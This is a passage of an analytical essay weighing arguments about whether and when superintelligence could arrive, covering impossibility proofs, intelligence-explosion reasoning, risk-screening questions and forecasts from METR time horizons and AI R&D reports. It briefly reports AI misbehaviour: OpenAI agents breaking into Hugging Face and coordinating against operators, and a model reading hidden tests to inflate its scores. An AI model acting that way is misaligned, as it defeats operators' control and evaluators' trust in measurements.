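Guerzhoy raises a decisive objection to the proof in its published form, which is that it would also rule out tasks computers can learn. He replaces the situations and behaviours with pictures and labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used in image-recognition research. No line of the proof has to change, so it would follow that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet computers learned to do it well in 2012. He adds that the proof would rule out an even easier task, sorting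 pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

Repairing the argument would take a lot of work, because it would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that such behaviour is hard to learn. Another approach is to look for some part of human behaviour that can't be learned from examples. For example, people can encrypt a message with pen and paper, and no program could learn to predict the result without the secret key. But no other person could predict it either, so a program's failure would be little evidence against human-level AI. The task may also become much easier if the examples include the person's working.

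Any repair would also have to account for the assumptions built into learning methods. Some networks work well on photographs because of how engineers arrange their connections, but would do badly on random data. Nobody knows whether a similarly good arrangement exists for human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that one does.

van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. To support that with a theorem, they would need one about human data itself.

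An older theorem shows how little a result of this kind may matter in practice. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network with just two hidden units and one output unit. They proved that deciding whether any setting of its connections fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, which puts it among the problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Engineers now train networks with billions of connections. The theorem still holds, but *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that it concerns the worst cases, and the cases that engineers meet may be much easier. The article also warns optimists that training may not find a good setting even when one exists.

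Even a repaired version of the 2024 proof would fail the last of the three tests, because it would cover only machines that learn to imitate people from examples of their behavior. A superintelligence would have to do cognitive work better than people do, but it wouldn't have to resemble them. Chess programs, for example, have become better than any human by playing against themselves, without human games to copy.

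### An argument from complexity

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no computer model can capture. They add that the world people live in is open-ended and "non-ergodic", which roughly means that past averages are a poor guide to the future.

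Much of this may be true. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will say next, and perhaps nobody ever will. But people manage in this unpredictable world without an exact model of it or of one another, so the argument depends on showing that a machine would need one.

Landgrebe and Smith also criticize the test scores that their opponents cite, partly because some systems have seen the test material during training. Where they are right, there is less evidence that AGI is close, but this doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

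### The argument that it must

The best-known argument on the other side is I. J. Good's, from 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in 2010. In the terms used here, it has three premises:

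1. People will build AGI.
2. Somebody will improve on it, and the result will be a system more capable than any human.
3. Designing AI is cognitive work, so that system will design a better one, which will design a better one still, and so on up to superintelligence.

Chalmers allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. So even his version of the argument doesn't show that superintelligence must arrive whatever people do.

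The first premise is a forecast, and nothing in the argument supports any particular date. The second premise is plausible if people build AGI by a method that can be improved, for instance one that works better with more computing power.

The third premise contains a hidden assumption about the size of the improvements. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign makes a system 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on for ever. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the original. An explosion requires improvements that don't shrink like this. Chalmers needed to assume, roughly, that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems by at least the same proportion.

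Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given enough support to such assumptions. He disputes the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and finds that neither Chalmers's defence of it nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom's overcomes the case for scepticism. If he is right, a sudden explosion is unproven. But his paper isn't an argument that superintelligence cannot arrive, since it could still arrive slowly as people add computing power and improve the methods.

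History supports his doubts about growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that ideas become harder to find in industries from farming to computer chips, which have needed more and more research to keep up a steady rate of progress. But better AI, unlike better wheat, can do research on AI, so the history of those industries doesn't show whether this extra help would make up for the growing difficulty.

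### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much help from AI would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. The answer depends on a chain of three effects. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a system of a given ability takes less computing power. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable systems. More capable systems then add to the research.

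For the first effect, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. For the second, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and find that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

So AI can keep its own progress going only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles the research effort. This works out at roughly 15% more research productivity for each point. With the symbols they use, where ε is the response of research effort to capability, the condition is

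1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

The 1 comes from the equal growth of efficiency and effort, and 6.5 is the strength of the link from efficiency to capability.

They have almost no direct evidence about ε, so they make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools did not clearly help engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points would multiply research effort by about 1.5, not 2. AI would help a great deal, but progress would still slow if people stopped adding researchers and chips.

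The gap between 9% and 15% isn't a safe margin. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. Putting that into the same formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Other errors would widen the gap. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up all of the research. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold if progress were the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its internal coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

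The 9% is also an average, and they think the figure has been rising. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Even if AI progress did pass the threshold, it might soon fall back below it. Suppose half the computing cost of training goes on a process that AI can make cheaper, and half on a process that it can't. Even if AI made the first process free, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". AI might also improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at everything else, in which case it wouldn't be superintelligent.

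The threshold doesn't determine whether superintelligence arrives, either. It concerns what AI could do without more researchers or chips, but companies are still buying more chips. The calculation also leaves out the money that better AI earns, which can pay for them. Superintelligence could arrive without an explosion, and even if AI progress did accelerate, the acceleration could end before reaching superintelligence. The estimates are therefore much more useful for judging speed than for judging whether superintelligence is possible.

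### "No barrier in principle, so only a matter of time"

Häggström and his colleagues agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, since thinking is a physical process. Some people conclude that it is only a matter of time, with or without an intelligence explosion. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the physics. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a kind of computation, but deny that anyone can build a human-like mind in practice.

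The proof fails, but Fodor is still right that a technology won't necessarily be built just because it is possible. People have proposed a tunnel under the Bering Strait for over a century, and it would break no law of nature, but nobody has built one.

The claim that superintelligence is "only a matter of time" would be right if the yearly chance of success never fell below some fixed level above zero. To take two cases for illustration, if the chance is 1% every year, success becomes practically certain if people keep trying long enough. But if the chance is 10% this year and halves every year after that, because money runs out or governments lose interest, the chance that anyone ever succeeds is only about 19%. Anyone making this claim therefore has to argue that people will keep trying and that the remaining problems won't become too hard, which depends on economics and politics as much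 as physics. Even if superintelligence were certain to come eventually, that would be no reason to expect it by 2040 or 2100.

### What happened to earlier claims that machines could not

People who expect superintelligence often cite the many things machines can now do that people once said they never would. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it could do almost nothing except play chess. Since chess turned out not to require general intelligence, Deep Blue's victory was weaker evidence that AGI was coming than Hofstadter would have expected in 1979.

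Van Rooij and colleagues quote the linguist Margaret Masterman, who wrote in 1965 that all the possible patterns of word use in a national language "cannot possibly be found in any finite time", however large the computers. This may still be literally true, since nobody has shown that a program has found every pattern. But a program doesn't need to find every pattern to write well, and today's chatbots refute the stronger claim that computers could never learn to write fluent English from patterns in text.

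They also quote the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who wrote in 1963 that people who expect machines to think as humans do misunderstand human thought. Nobody has proved him wrong, and even the arrival of superintelligence might not, because a machine could outperform us at every kind of work and still think quite differently from us.

The optimists of that period did no better. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Almost seventy years later, researchers still disagree about whether any machine does.

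The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who says a machine will never do something just because they can't see how it would. But they are a biased sample, because people remember the claims that machines overturned, and the tasks that machines still can't do may be the hardest ones. Some claims have also held up because somebody proved them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and this applies to future machines too. But nobody has shown that people can do it either, and a superintelligence would only have to be better than people.

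## Deciding whether a possibility deserves serious analysis

No known argument rules out superintelligence or guarantees it. The same is true of countless other frightening possibilities, and nobody can study them all, so anyone with a research budget has to choose. It makes no sense to wait until a danger has been shown to be probable, because the purpose of the research is to find out whether it is.

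### Why the bar for studying is lower than the bar for acting

Suppose a shopkeeper has £10,000 of stock in her basement, and a neighbour mentions that an old water main may run under the building. She thinks it 5% likely that the pipe exists. If it does, she puts the chance that it will burst and ruin everything at 5%. She could move the stock somewhere safe for £50. (All the figures are illustrative.)

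Her expected loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × 0.05 × £10,000 = £25, so it isn't worth spending £50 to move the stock. But for £5 the water company will tell her whether the pipe is there. If it is, her expected loss rises to £500, and moving the stock for £50 leaves her £450 better off on average. If it isn't, she leaves the stock where it is, as she would have done anyway. The answer is therefore worth 0.05 × £450 = £22.50 to her, far more than the £5 it costs.

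That £22.50 is the value of information, or how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone studies the question first. At these prices, moving the stock without asking beats doing nothing only if she thinks the pipe is more than 10% likely. Asking is worthwhile from about 1.1%, roughly a ninth of that threshold, until she is 90% sure and might as well just move the stock.

The calculation assumes that the company's records are perfect. If they showed an existing pipe only one time in ten, the answer would be worth £2.25, and she should keep her £5. Research on superintelligence is more like the unreliable records, so its value depends on how much it could reveal as well as how likely the danger is.

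### Five screening questions

Most possibilities can't be priced as neatly as a basement, but five questions, in this order, sort them fairly quickly:

1. Is there a mechanism by which the disaster could happen?
2. Does the opposite action carry an equally plausible disaster?
3. Could a study change what anybody decides?
4. What would the study cost, including what the same people would otherwise have done?
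5. Is there time to study the question later?

The second question comes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which have the form "A can lead to B, B would be terrible, so we shouldn't do A." Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, he should listen to anyone who says it might be loaded, even though nobody has a reason to think it is. But people can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any choice, including doing nothing, could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

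Hansson, writing about nanotechnology, proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. One fear was that armies would attack with flying robots the size of insects, but the robots could equally well gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether the bad result is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology that received the money instead. When the original argument and the alternative are equally strong, the original gives no reason to act either way.

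Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use similar reasoning about dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. But there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the expected losses cancel. (Someone can also try to make up for a tiny probability by inventing an enormous loss, a problem known as Pascal's mugging, which "When a probability is too small to drive the decision" discusses.)

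### Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air

At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley about building an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the mechanism. The bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, until the reaction had spread around the planet.

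For this fear, the answer to the first question was clearly yes. On the second, refusing to build the bomb was also dangerous, since Germany might build one first. But the physicist Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, told the writer Pearl Buck in a 1959 interview that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he meant it, the answer to the third question was also yes, because a bad result would have stopped the project. The study needed only a few physicists working on paper.

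Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a runaway reaction was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Compton and Robert Oppenheimer agreed in 1942 that they needed more experiments. The first test went ahead in July 1945 without any data on those reactions.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret 1946 report. A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The three men didn't know the true fusion rate, so they assumed a high one, based on the size of the nuclei. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only far bigger bombs could have reached the temperatures that worried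 them. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

Assuming the worst about the missing number was a good method, since the conclusion would hold under almost any later measurement. The report still called for further work, and in the early 1950s an accelerator at Oak Ridge supplied the data. Wiescher and Langanke say that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Bethe gave a separate argument, based on stars, in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. Nuclear reactions are less frequent around a bomb than in a star, and even in the sun they would take several million years to use up the carbon.

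The often repeated story that the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world is poor evidence of how much risk they accepted. The figure comes from Buck's interview with Compton, 17 years after the Berkeley meeting, and writers disagree about what he told her. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would proceed only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. According to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he allegedly approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. The first number is a limit and the second an estimate, and they differ by a factor of nine. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air wouldn't ignite, and the 1946 report compares energies without giving a probability.

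### An asteroid that might have hit Earth in 2032

The risk from asteroids is easier to quantify. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of a large impact is about one in a billion each year, and governments still spend a lot on assessing the risk because an impact could kill so many people.

In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notification when an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It issued one for 2024 YR4 on 29 January 2025, giving 22 December 2032 as the possible impact date. Here too the threshold for acting is much higher than for watching. The space agencies' planning group recommends that authorities start preparing people on the ground only when the chance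 passes 10%.

NASA's estimate of the chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to about 0.004% six days later, though nobody had made a mistake. Early observations showed only that the asteroid would be somewhere in a long strip of space on the day of the possible impact, and Earth was inside that strip. For illustration, if the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long and every position is equally likely, Earth's width of about 13,000 kilometres takes up 1% of it. If better observations cut the strip to 430,000 kilometres with Earth still inside, the chance rises to 3%. If the next cut leaves Earth outside, the chance drops almost to zero. Even at the peak, a miss was about 97% likely, so the later fall doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

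Waiting would have been a bad idea, though, because the asteroid was moving away and would be too faint to observe from about spring 2025 until 2028. If the danger had been real, a delay would have used up several of the years available for a mission to deflect it.

### Aliens and superintelligence

The same questions help with less familiar dangers. The table compares a landing by hostile aliens within ten years with a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

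| Question | Hostile aliens land | Superintelligence causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Physics allows it, but nobody has found any aliens | Companies are trying to build such systems, and AI agents already sometimes act against their operators' wishes |
| Opposite disaster | Hiding could lose us help as easily as greeting them could invite an attack | Depends on the measure: a ban could lose us great benefits, but a study probably wouldn't |
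| Could change a decision | Hardly, until there is something to look at | Yes, because people choose what to build and release |
| Cost | Low for searching the sky, enormous for a planetary defence | Low compared with spending on AI, but skilled people are scarce |
| Time to study later | Probably | Perhaps not, if the early forecasts are right |

The possibility of alien visitors deserves only a cheap investigation. In 2022 NASA commissioned a panel on unexplained sightings in the sky, with a budget of no more than $100,000. The panel reported in 2023 that it had found no reason to conclude that any of them were extraterrestrial. If a telescope detected a large ship heading for Earth, the answers in the middle column would change immediately.

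Superintelligence passes, but the second question needs more explanation than fits in a table. Someone who says "superintelligence could kill everyone, so nobody should ever build it" has to apply Hansson's test of alternative effects, because superintelligence might also save everyone, perhaps by stopping a pandemic. If the two outcomes were equally plausible, this argument for a ban would fail, but we would still need research to find out whether they really were.

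Research can also do harm. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk seriously, but he is torn about practical alignment work, such as training chatbots to avoid harmful answers. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that this work makes AI more attractive to customers and investors, and so brings dangerous systems closer. His objection is a good reason to prefer research that does less to improve products. For example, a study measuring how often AI agents disobey improves a product much less than a method for making them obey.

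Nielsen also thinks it's a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument for or against the risk, and he sees few people change their minds about anything big. If he is right, a general paper on whether AI will destroy us may have almost no effect on anyone's decisions. A test of a particular system could still affect whether a company releases it, even if no one there changes their mind about superintelligence.

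### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell has tried to justify taking AI risk seriously with as few assumptions as possible. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence is just a matter of time, and we can't be confident that it is more than ten years away. We should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five.
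2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could slowly lose control of their own future.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology we can't be confident of surviving is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. (The post came up earlier under its subtitle, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*.)

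Chappell could drop "just a matter of time", which is hard to defend, because the fourth premise needs only the 1%. The conclusion is a bigger problem because it combines investigation and precautions, which need different levels of justification. The premises are enough to justify investigation, but they can't justify precautions in general, because the argument leaves out the downsides of taking them. Chappell leaves the form of the response open and says he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing at all, and the argument does work against their view.

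In an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he called anything from about 0.1% to 5% a reasonable estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from any cause this century, and leaned towards 1%. He admitted that the numbers were basically made up. Even 0.1% is about 10,000 times the chance of a large asteroid impact over a hundred years, using the estimate above. This compares a guess with a measurement, but the risk would be worth looking into even if the guess were far too high.

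### Low odds in any one decade

A commenter objected to the 1%, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades and that each has a very small chance. Chappell replied that it is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen astonishing progress in AI, and in which a fair number of experts think further progress of this kind could soon produce superintelligence.

The commenter wasn't persuaded. He said that most of the ideas behind today's AI are decades old, and that the only major innovation of the past ten years was the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern chatbots. He also pointed out that early excitement can mislead. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against "exaggerated ideas" about the powers of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. The first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, followed about a hundred years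 later. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still have left a 1% chance of rapid progress.

Another commenter, David Mathers, supposed that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, or 2.5% per decade if the chance is spread evenly. He divided that by five to allow for doubts about the next ten years and got 0.5%, which he thought was still worth worrying about. The 25% is itself a guess, so this doesn't refute the objection, but it shows that someone can be quite sceptical without putting the probability anywhere near zero.

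The first commenter said that even a 1% chance within a decade wouldn't change his conclusion, so the exact figure matters less than the argument suggests. He thinks extra research would achieve little, because universities and companies already work on AI safety and nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. In the shopkeeper's problem, this would be like the water company having almost no records.

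This objection is stronger than the one about decades, but it has weakened since he made it in January 2026. He thought the AI of the time posed no risk of extinction. Six months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and investigators could read the messages the agents had exchanged. Researchers can now study why AI systems coordinate against their operators' wishes. Nobody knows how much of what they learn will apply to superintelligence, so the research is less valuable, but it still has some value. He also points out that others already work on the problem, which is a reason to check what they have covered before funding more work.

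### Whether vivid threats crowd out known harms

O'Shaughnessy fears that concern about superintelligence is drawing attention away from present harms, and gives examples from 2023. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading AI companies, but these applied only to models more powerful than any then available and did little to hold the companies accountable for the products they were selling. Sam Altman of OpenAI won praise from both parties when he testified to Congress, where he talked about future systems and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy adds that when governments treat AI as a national security issue, they discuss it in forums that exclude civil-rights groups.

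These examples show that talk of superintelligence can be convenient for AI companies, but not that Congress would otherwise have dealt with privacy, which it had failed to settle for years before anyone there worried about superintelligence. Most of the examples also concern politicians' attention, which is much scarcer than research money. A hearing on superintelligence takes up an afternoon that could have gone to copyright, but a computer scientist who tests whether AI agents follow instructions is probably not taking time away from a privacy case. Her results would also help people whom today's agents might harm. A funder who shares O'Shaughnessy's worry can start with such research, which would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

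## Weighing the evidence for an arrival date

Test scores, trends and company reports are all evidence about when superintelligence might arrive. But we need a starting estimate before we can tell how much any of them should change our view.

### A starting estimate from past efforts

Other big technical efforts give a very wide range, from about three years for the atomic bomb to more than seventy, so far, for fusion power. An effort that has already failed for decades is more likely to be one of the hard ones. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace allows for this. If an effort had a 1-in-k chance of success in its first year and has failed for n years, the chance that it succeeds within the next m years is

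m / (k − 1 + n + m)

AI became a research field in 1956, so n is 70. Suppose, for illustration, that its founders had a 1% chance of building superintelligence in the first year, which makes k 100. The chance of success by the end of 2040 is then 14/183, or about 8%, and by 2100 it is about 30%. Laplace's own version assumes even odds in the first year and gives about 16% by 2040.

The rule gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Its 8% is only a starting estimate, and it is too low if progress depends more on effort than on the passage of time.

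### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The best-known trend in AI is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. METR pays skilled people to carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives an AI system several attempts at each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the task gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so a system with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the AI system itself usually finishes them several times faster.

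In January 2026 METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. To see what such growth implies, suppose the horizon has reached 16 hours and the trend continues to 2,000 hours, roughly what a person works in a year. That is a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. How long seven doublings take depends on which models go into the fit:

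| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 16 to 2,000 hours (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

A forecaster who uses only the latest models will notice a real acceleration sooner, but will have fewer data points and can mistake a lucky year for a trend. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would add about five months to the last row.

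METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the first results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028.

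An AI system with a 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't be a superintelligence. It would succeed about half the time at year-long projects of the kind METR tests, which have clear instructions and mostly come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who lack an experienced colleague's background. To forecast superintelligence from that horizon, we have to assume that AI will make similar progress on other kinds of work, including work that can't be checked automatically, and that it will eventually beat the best specialists.

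### Where the measurements run out

Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

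Cheating makes this much worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes found ways to read the hidden tests or the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

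Multiplying task length by the same amount may not always add the same difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made the trend look steeper than it was. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the speed, because the horizon still doubled about every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which were both beyond it.

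Doubts about the measurements don't all favour later dates. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### A benchmark that rose from 0.5% to 99.9%

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI system scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and about 30% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, which the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

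The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness treats every company's model alike. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information is available to the model during a long task. Neither score is wrong, but only the 62.7% from the standard harness should be compared with other companies' scores.

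A benchmark is saturated when scores get so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good systems from better ones. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would show that a system can learn small games, but not that it can run a hospital or choose a promising line of research. The foundation itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Once developers know what a test looks like, they can also train their systems on similar puzzles, which may raise the score without improving the systems' other abilities much.

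The rise still counts as evidence. Suppose such a rapid gain had a 40% chance of happening if superintelligence will arrive by 2040 and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise the starting estimate of 8% to about 15%. Doubling the odds again for every other benchmark that rises would be a mistake, because the same improvements in the models drive many of those gains.

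AI systems do less well on tests of judgement. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If superintelligence were close, we would expect these results to improve quickly.

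### How much AI research AI systems do

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. These figures are more relevant than game scores to when superintelligence will arrive, because the work is real and because AI that speeds up AI research could make every later milestone arrive sooner. Unfortunately, the companies choose what to measure and publish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some of the most detailed figures. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

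On METR's tasks, the best systems succeed about half the time at a week's work, while in OpenAI's own research they succeed slightly less than half the time at work that takes two to four hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time in real research is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate these lengths by a factor of more than thirty.

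Naam is right that a horizon measured on benchmarks shouldn't be taken as the horizon in real work. But if the real-work horizon were always thirty times shorter, that would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent rate. His stronger point is that the gap is growing, because the horizon in real work has lengthened more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The gap may be growing less than it appears, however. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the tasks they hand over as the agents improved, according to the Russian site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If people give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

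The same article reports that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models, though one researcher credited an agent with important ideas. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, that gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and the agents mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Astra.

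### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it reported that its rate of progress had less than doubled, and it let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times as high (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR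 called this share very uncertain and said the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has since changed its position. She says the company now states, in its latest filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The August statement therefore no longer supports the claim that progress hasn't doubled.

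There are still good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. He finds a speed-up of about 1.4 times after allowing for that. METR's defenders reply that the scores weren't its main evidence, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also concedes that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison.

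Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. According to the ixbt article, OpenAI estimates that the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, which is far less than a doubling.

Staff impressions shouldn't settle the question of when superintelligence will arrive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because the employees had put little effort into them. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk.

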